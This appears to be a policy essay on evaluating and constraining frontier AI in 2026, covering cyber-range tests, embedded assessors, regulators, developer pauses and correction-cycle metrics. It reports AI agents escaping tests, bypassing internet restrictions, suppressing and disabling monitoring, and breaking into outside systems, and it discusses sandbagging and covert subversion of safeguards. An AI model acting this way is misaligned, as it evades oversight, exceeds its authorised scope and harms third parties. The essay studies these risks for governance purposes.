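Suppose, as a simplified example, that the five longest tasks in a suite each take people 16 hours and that β in METR's formula is 1. A model judged on those five tasks alone has a horizon of 24 hours if it completes three and 64 hours if it completes four. One task, which a model might pass or fail by luck, changes the estimate by 40 hours. METR fits its curve to the whole suite, which reduces the effect, but the shorter tasks add little information once a model passes almost all of them.

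Longer tasks, such as those in METR's November 2026 suite, raise the limit, but they are expensive to make. Timing three professionals on each of 20 month-long tasks would take five years of skilled work. Longer tasks also help only briefly, because at the current pace even a suite whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as today's horizon will reach its limit in a year.

AI models beat AISI's hardest cyber test even sooner. The test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range, a simulated network that models try to break into. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for corporate, management and research systems. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The range took five months to prepare. AISI built it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and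 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Nobody had planted a weakness in the range for the models to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used it. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

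| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models had to take administrative control of the research systems. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The conditions of the test limit what the results mean:

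- AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI looked for intruders or responded to them.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users, unlike that of most companies.
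- The models had no internet connection, no passwords and no human help.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended.

AISI's review missed a router mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Because of that mistake, these runs can't show whether the models could have broken in from the planned starting point. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version will test one starting position outside the network and one inside. The comparison between models is sounder, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a range that both its successors solved every time.

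AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. That is a fair description of the models' skill, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might all improve their performance. But it would be misleading as an estimate of how often attacks on real companies would succeed, since a competent security team might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own.

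Whether a model passes a test can depend on its token budget. When AISI estimated cyber time horizons in February 2026, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. Under the February limit, AISI would probably have recorded repeated failures and overestimated how secure the network was.

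Twelve successes in 12 runs show, with 95% confidence, that the model solves this range at least 78% of the time. They don't show how much harder a network it could handle. Tests with partial scores or several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Evaluators can tell from that average that the test will soon stop being useful.

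Some cyber tests still have room at the top. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of challenges on real software and hardware, on which the model succeeded at 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. (The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the levels are rough.)

The main bottleneck is probably a shortage of people who can build such tests. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, which any government can afford. But a range takes five months to build, and in that time the length of task that models can complete probably more than doubles. AISI would therefore have to design each range for models much more capable than those it can study at the time, and Zero Energy shows how hard it is to guess the size of that gap.

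### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Evaluators depend less on artificial tests if they can study what models do in a developer's ordinary work. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. An evaluator embedded at a developer can also examine records of training and internal use, where a model may have fewer cues that it is being tested.

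On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same "employee-like access" that Anthropic had offered. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them.

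| Assessor | What it examines | Duration or extent | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring depends on further agreement | Selected checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
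| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, evaluations and results, safety case documents, approved researchers |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards.
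- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If any of these claims proved seriously wrong, it would matter to people well outside OpenAI. The third claim is especially valuable because no laboratory test can settle it.

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This is close to what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls confirmation, which means checking whether a developer's own assessments support its conclusions.

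The rules on publication differ between organisations. Apollo will publish two reports that include their limitations and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Transluce will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

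Apollo may use information from conversations with employees only if it can establish the facts independently or if OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This improves on the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about the company would be unwise to raise the concern with the assessors.

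OpenAI says it is giving outsiders deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. AI companies have reason to be cautious, since an assessor could take trade secrets to a rival.

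Critics have compared the agreements with what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each. According to Mowshowitz, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argued that the structure would make it easy to hide things. They may have a grievance against the company, but they worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and know what outsiders can miss.

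The critics are right that the assessors do not have employee-like access. An employee can follow a surprising result from one team to another, ask colleagues about it and still be there when the next model arrives. An assessor with a fixed scope and a list of approved contacts is mostly limited to questions that OpenAI has already agreed to ask. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

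He also welcomes the agreements as a first step, since OpenAI made them voluntarily and the assessors are credible. The next round will show whether they lead to more. Transluce's follow-up is supposed to include information on how evaluation results influence decisions to release a model. If OpenAI provides it, outsiders could begin to judge whether the company acts on its evidence, which matters more than how many tests it runs.

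### Judging a system more capable than its judge

An evaluator with all four things may eventually face a system that is better than any person at the task being evaluated. Whether people can still judge its work depends on the task, because for some tasks checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that 89 and 97 do.

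Outsiders can judge a system's work most easily when it is a formally checkable proof. The system writes out each step in a precise language, and a small computer program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones by an accepted rule. Even if finding the proof takes abilities that no human has, checking it does not, so people could accept a correct proof from a system they did not trust at all.

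People still have to check that the system has proved what they wanted to know. Suppose it proves that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list. If someone has put the wrong address on the list, the program can leak data even though the proof is valid. Writing a good specification requires human judgement, and it gets harder as the goal gets vaguer.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can come fairly close to this easy case. In Zero Energy, a model succeeded if it obtained specific secret data, so AISI could recognise success without being able to devise the attack. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't break in may lack the skill, run out of tokens or be hiding what it can do. Outsiders can therefore show that a system has a dangerous ability much more reliably than they can show that it lacks one.

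Open-ended advice is especially hard for outsiders to judge. If a health minister asks an AI system how to reorganise a country's hospitals, officials can check the arithmetic and the sources in its answer. But the plan may depend on a prediction of how thousands of doctors and patients will behave, which nobody in the ministry could have made or can confirm. The results will take years to appear, and by then a recession or an epidemic may have affected them as much as the plan did. Officials will also have no way to see how a different plan would have turned out.

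The minister might rely on the system's track record instead of its reasoning. Rost finds some support for this in the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. On this view, people do not need to understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its performance independently. If the ministry uses the same system to write the plan and to measure its success, the assessment is not independent.

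Track records are also weak evidence when failures are rare. If 300 independent pieces of advice all turned out well, the minister could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1%. Governments reorganise their hospitals too rarely to build such a record, and the developer would have replaced the system with a newer one that had no record long before the first results arrived. A good record also wouldn't distinguish a safe system from one that behaves well only until it has power.

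Patients can trust surgeons whose work they don't understand because other surgeons of roughly equal skill can inspect an operation, train the next generation and testify when something goes wrong. A system more capable than everyone at a task has no human equals to inspect it. Rost warns that such a system may understand its overseers far better than they understand it, reversing the usual relationship between an overseer and a delegate.

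Other AI systems can help close part of the gap. Research that Rost cites suggests weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models. A second system could also look for the weakest point in the hospital plan, and a mistake is often easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But the second system's work also needs checking. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, found that the AI agents' analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". And if the second system finds no mistake in the plan, the minister still can't be sure the plan is sound.

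The minister can make the advice easier to judge by asking the system for predictions that can be checked within months, and by trying the plan in two hospitals before the other 200. Officials should decide beforehand which results would count as failure, and someone other than the system should collect the results. This takes time, and a small trial can't test a plan that works only if the whole country adopts it at once. The minister would then have to either trust the system or give up whatever benefit the plan might have brought.

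## Who can constrain a frontier system

Even if an evaluator correctly judges a model dangerous, the model keeps running until someone stops it. Stopping it takes legal authority over the developer, the practical means to do it, and the willingness to accept the consequences. OpenAI had all three in August 2026, when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. It owned the models, ran the computers and decided the delay was worthwhile.

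At other times that year, those who might have constrained a frontier system lacked the authority, the means or the will. The European Commission could not enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models until August 2, three weeks after the break-in. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company cannot reliably stop conduct that its monitors don't show. President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he considers it vital to national interests, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

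### The European Commission

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the European Commission's powers increase in steps. The Commission's AI Office can formally request information from a developer and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate the model. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission may then ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

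So far the Commission has used only the first step, requesting information. It sent its first requests within a month of gaining the power. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Further questions followed about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

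In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months is fairly fast for a regulator with new powers, but it is also about one doubling time for frontier systems.

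Lawyers disagree about whether these powers cover a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Joana Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Yet Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Perhaps developers must assess the risks from the start, but the Commission will step in only after an escape. In that case, it could punish a developer for an incident like the one at Hugging Face but not prevent it.

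Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Joana Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. That makes it hard to interpret how the Act applies to unreleased models. The Act also exempts research. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies may well contest that in court.

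An order against a single model may also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can say it has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggests that regulators instead spell out what developers must do, such as cutting off internet access until they have fixed a safety problem. This seems better when developers replace their models every few months, because a rule about testing would also apply to the next model.

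The Commission's means and willingness to act are less certain than its authority. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office has the necessary powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately. Civil society groups, members of parliament and researchers write in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, which the EU should learn to verify. Joana Soares reports that OpenAI had already failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Strong action would also strain relations with the United States, since Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

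### Federal and state powers in the United States

The White House has relied mainly on promises. On September 29, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

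The accord now has some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make the accord easier to check. However, an auditor who finds a dangerous fault reports it to the company's own board, and the accord gives no official the power to fine a company that misses a deadline or to stop its models.

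The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when companies failed to take reasonable care of customers' data. This authority suits a case in which a developer advertised safeguards that it didn't have. It is a weaker basis for action against a developer that is candid about a dangerous model, or when the victim is another business. In October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding records on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. It also intends to make senior executives testify under oath.

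The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. He has also warned that companies could use safety to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors. Ferguson is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump announced on October 4. The group is considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies and has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

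California has gone furthest in trying to constrain frontier systems. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His two claims are that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

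OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. No court has ruled on either claim.

The nuisance claim concerns a company's conduct rather than its products, so if a court accepts it, California could constrain a model that a company never releases, as long as testing it endangers other people. The penalties are small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI organisations would owe $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents, or to give up profits from unsafe practices, would matter much more.

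Such an order would be hard to write, because a judge would have to specify what OpenAI must do while its methods keep changing. The case could also easily outlast the models that prompted it. But Bonta has shown he is willing to act even though California has a lot to lose. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Officials find it harder to restrain an industry as their state's budget comes to depend on it more.

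### OpenAI's plan for a federal evaluator

None of these American measures gives an official the power to examine every frontier model before release. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that Congress create this power. Congress would first make CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, a permanent body with its own funding and faster hiring. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them.

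The evaluators would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but they couldn't block its release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the plan's title, argues that such a gate binds only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. Suppose developers submit n models in some period and the evaluators can finish k of them in time. The share of models that they evaluate is then

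s = min(1, k/n)

With five models submitted, the deadline makes a large difference:

| Evaluations finished in time | If developers may proceed at the deadline | If developers must wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No model comes out unevaluated | No model is late |
| 2 | Three models come out unevaluated | Three models are late |
| 0 | Five models come out unevaluated | Five models are late |

The burden of a staff shortage at the agency falls on the public if developers may proceed without an evaluation, and on developers if they must wait for one. Developers that have to wait will therefore lobby for more evaluators. Those that can proceed have less reason to, and any that dislike scrutiny would benefit from a weak agency. Understaffing is a practical concern, since CAISSI still had no permanent leader in November.

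Even with enough staff to evaluate every model, the outcome would still depend on the developer. Suppose evaluators can test two of every five models before release and recognise every dangerous model they test, and there is a 70% chance that a developer holds back a model after a serious finding. The chance that evaluation keeps a dangerous model from the public is then 28% (0.4 × 0.7). Unlimited staff would raise it to 70%, and raising it further would require more cooperative developers or a power to block releases.

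There is still a good case for the design. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could halt every release by doing nothing, and a government could delay one company's model while rushing another's. OpenAI also wants several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, and wants CAISI to take on new duties only as it gains the staff and funding for them. A new agency that blocked a safe model because of a faulty test could quickly lose credibility.

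The evaluations could have some force without a veto. A company that released a model against published advice would have to explain itself to its customers and, if something went wrong, perhaps to a court, since the plan rejects blanket protection from liability. Federal agencies would also have to avoid frontier systems that lacked a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that let the time for evaluation run out might lose government customers.

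OpenAI's leaders also see wide release as a source of safety. Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison fits ordinary faults well, but not irreversible harms.

The design is therefore a sensible start, but too weak for the most dangerous models. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Time limits on blocks, published reasons and quick court review would reduce the risk of abuse. The agency would still need just as many skilled evaluators, because with poor tests it would block the wrong models.

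Khan also worries that Congress could override California's SB 53 before a federal system is working, which could leave a long gap with neither in force. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Congress could do that in a single vote. But there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and CAISI would need years to develop them and to certify outside assessors. Even definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal evaluator is operating.

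A check at release also misses models that stay inside a company. OpenAI's plan is meant to cover these through periodic assessments by certified outsiders. However, it would require companies to report only safety incidents involving deployed models, so it might not have required a report on the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in began in a test less than six weeks after OpenAI published the plan.

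### What the new Congress could pass

Any such law has to pass Congress, which Democrats won control of in November 2026. Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stricter rules, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which opponents use to delay a vote indefinitely. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators. Overriding a veto by Trump takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that overcoming a filibuster is probably achievable and that overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern.

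He sees four ways for Congress to make progress anyway:

- It can pass measures that both parties like, such as better protection against the theft of model weights.
- It can attach others to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill.
- Senators can question nominees for jobs that affect AI, and reject them.
- Committees can make company staff answer questions under oath, for example about which models they are training.

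Wiblin's main candidate for a must-pass bill is proper funding for CAISSI, which would raise the k in OpenAI's plan. Hearings would help outsiders notice and evaluate problems. He considers it essential to slow the leading companies down, but a rule that did so would probably still be vetoed.

Most of the public appears more willing than the president to constrain AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Wiblin cites another poll in which 67% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But AI wasn't one of the top three issues in the election. Wiblin expects that changing Trump's mind, or winning enough votes to override him, will take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. He recommends drafting good legislation now, because politicians who know little about AI may have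 to act within weeks of such an incident.

### Developers that stop themselves

The fastest constraints of 2026 came from the developers. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic announced its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers a wider pause in September. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) covers the release that OpenAI called off.

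| Made public in 2026 | Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
| August 31 | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
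| By September 25 | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in its added safeguards |
| September 28 | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved, though OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra |

A developer can stop a training run. Training software saves the model's state at intervals, so engineers can resume later without losing much work. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused without being ordered to, despite the expense and delay. In September, OpenAI acted within days of discovering that an agent had got around its internet restrictions, faster than any regulator could have.

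But the same companies also chose what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to resume, and outsiders had no say. The short pauses also did little to slow overall progress. At the current doubling time, even a complete two-week halt leaves the time horizon only about 8% shorter than it would otherwise have been. A pause this short helps if engineers use it to repair a known weakness, but it gives institutions hardly any time to catch up.

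A written promise still depends on the developer's choice, because the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change can be defended, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Anthropic also did pause some of its work six months later. But a pledge that lapses when competitors are close gives the least protection when competition is most intense.

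Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026) for slowing down so that safety research can catch up. A company can adopt one part of his proposal, embedded evaluators, on its own, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. The other part needs agreement from others, since Amodei wants AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress and governments to cooperate globally.

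The second part would do more to constrain the frontier, but it is harder to achieve. If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them falls behind, but each could gain by speeding up while the others wait. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, though it is easy to express support in public. A binding agreement would have to let each company check that its rivals had slowed down, and the companies would have to convince the authorities that it wasn't a cartel.

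Others oppose a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry doesn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example shows that a company can hold back a model when it sees a fault, but this doesn't protect anyone from a company that misses the fault or decides to take the risk.

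Trump's objection is harder to answer, because if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the United States could lose a lead it might need for its security, and China's systems might be no safer. But moving fast preserves that lead only if the companies can protect their models. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies, though he offers no direct evidence. If it is, faster American development also speeds up China's.

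### Published weights and systems abroad

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls, because users access the model over the internet and never hold a copy. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, it can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, or train it further to remove its safeguards.

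The European Commission could order the recall of an open model, and the provider would then have to stop offering it. Hosting sites might also delete their copies. But copies on private computers would keep working, so the last dependable chance to constrain the model is before publication. Under OpenAI's plan, a missed deadline is therefore much more serious for an open model than for one a company can still switch off.

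Open models often lag behind the best closed ones, which gives a society some time to prepare its defences, for instance by fixing the software flaws that frontier models can exploit. With a lag of a year, the best open model would have about an eighth of the frontier's time horizon at the current pace. But an ability that worried evaluators at the frontier would be freely available a year later, whatever the original developer had done to contain it.

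A government has little authority outside its borders, but systems developed abroad can still affect its people. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't halt a training run in California. When OpenAI's agents got into Australian government websites, it was California's attorney general who took the company to court. The US government can make training in China slower and more expensive by restricting the sale of advanced chips, but it has no authority over what a laboratory there builds.

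An international agreement would have to supply what national powers lack:

- a common threshold for when a system is too dangerous to train, use or publish;
- a way to verify that developers comply, such as checks on how they use their computing power;
- a duty to investigate and act within a fixed time when another country reports a dangerous system, including one still in testing;
- a joint rule on publishing weights, because one country's decision to allow it affects all the others.

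Governments have made only a modest start. Uuk reports that the EU is seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could bring a warning to the right people within hours, but a government that receives one can still let the system run if it has no duty to act.

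## How correction capacity could be measured

A warning can cross a border within hours while the remedy takes a year. That delay is the easiest part of correction capacity to measure, because it requires only dates. The correction cycle, L, is the sum of its four stages:

L = t(noticing) + t(evaluating) + t(deciding) + t(carrying out)

If D is the doubling time, the length of task that frontier systems can complete doubles L/D times before a remedy works, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). A society can lower L/D by speeding up its institutions or slowing down developers, and halving L has the same effect as doubling D.

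### Two delays, counted in doublings

The Australian government heard about the access at Medicare 84 days after it happened. At a doubling time of four months (about 122 days), that is roughly 0.7 doublings. This is only a lower limit for L, because it covers noticing alone. Officials still had to work out what the agents had done, choose a response and carry it out.

A much longer example is Illinois's audit law, which was signed in July 2026 and provides for audits from 2028, about 18 months later. That is 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, so the first auditors could face systems with a time horizon about 23 times as long as those of July 2026. The 18 months again exclude part of the cycle, since legislators had already spent time noticing the lack of audits and debating what to do about it.

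| Delay | Length | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | Doublings at seven months each | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification about Medicare | 84 days | 0.7 | 1.6 times | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Illinois audits | About 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 2.6 | 6 times |

The slower doubling time hardly changes the result for Medicare, but it cuts the factor for Illinois from 23 to 6. The ratio is an exponent, so over a long delay a modest difference in D makes a large difference to the factor. Anyone who publishes the factor should give it for both a fast and a slow doubling time.

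Neither factor measures harm, so a system that can complete tasks 23 times as long won't necessarily do 23 times the damage. The harm also depends on what the system can reach, how many copies are running, who is using it and how good the defences are. An older agent with an administrator's password may be more dangerous than a much more capable one with no internet connection. The ability to complete longer tasks also helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses.

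*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a similar comparison, called control lag, which occurs when the usual interval between important changes to AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. The paper notes that a lag doesn't prove that safeguards are failing, because existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or its developer may wait to deploy it until a response is ready. A high L/D is therefore a warning sign, and someone still has to check whether the old safeguards work on the new systems.

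A low L/D can also be falsely reassuring. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, or about 0.02 doublings. If agents can do irreparable damage in three days, a one-month correction cycle is far too long, even though it is only a quarter of a doubling. So L should also be compared with the time a harm takes to become permanent, which differs greatly between a biased hiring tool and stolen model weights.

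Measuring L properly requires five dates for each serious fault: when it began, when someone able to act learned of it, when the evaluation ended, when an authority decided, and when somebody confirmed that the remedy worked. The starting date is often the hardest to establish. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct it from logs if the developer kept them.

Unfixed faults also complicate the measurement. Suppose a country knows of ten faults. It fixed six of them in two months each, and four are still open after a year. The average time for the completed fixes is two months, which makes the country look quick because it leaves out the four that are still open. A fairer figure is the share of known faults fixed within one doubling time, which here is 60%.

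### Measuring oversight inside a developer

Speed is a poor measure of how well people check AI systems. The most detailed proposal for measuring this is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which lists 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. It defines oversight of AI research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

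One approach distinguishes how much oversight the work needs (oversight demand), how much an organisation could provide (oversight capacity), and how much it provides in practice. The oversight gap is the difference between what the work needs and what it gets. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers can still have a large gap if it skips reviews to save time or money.

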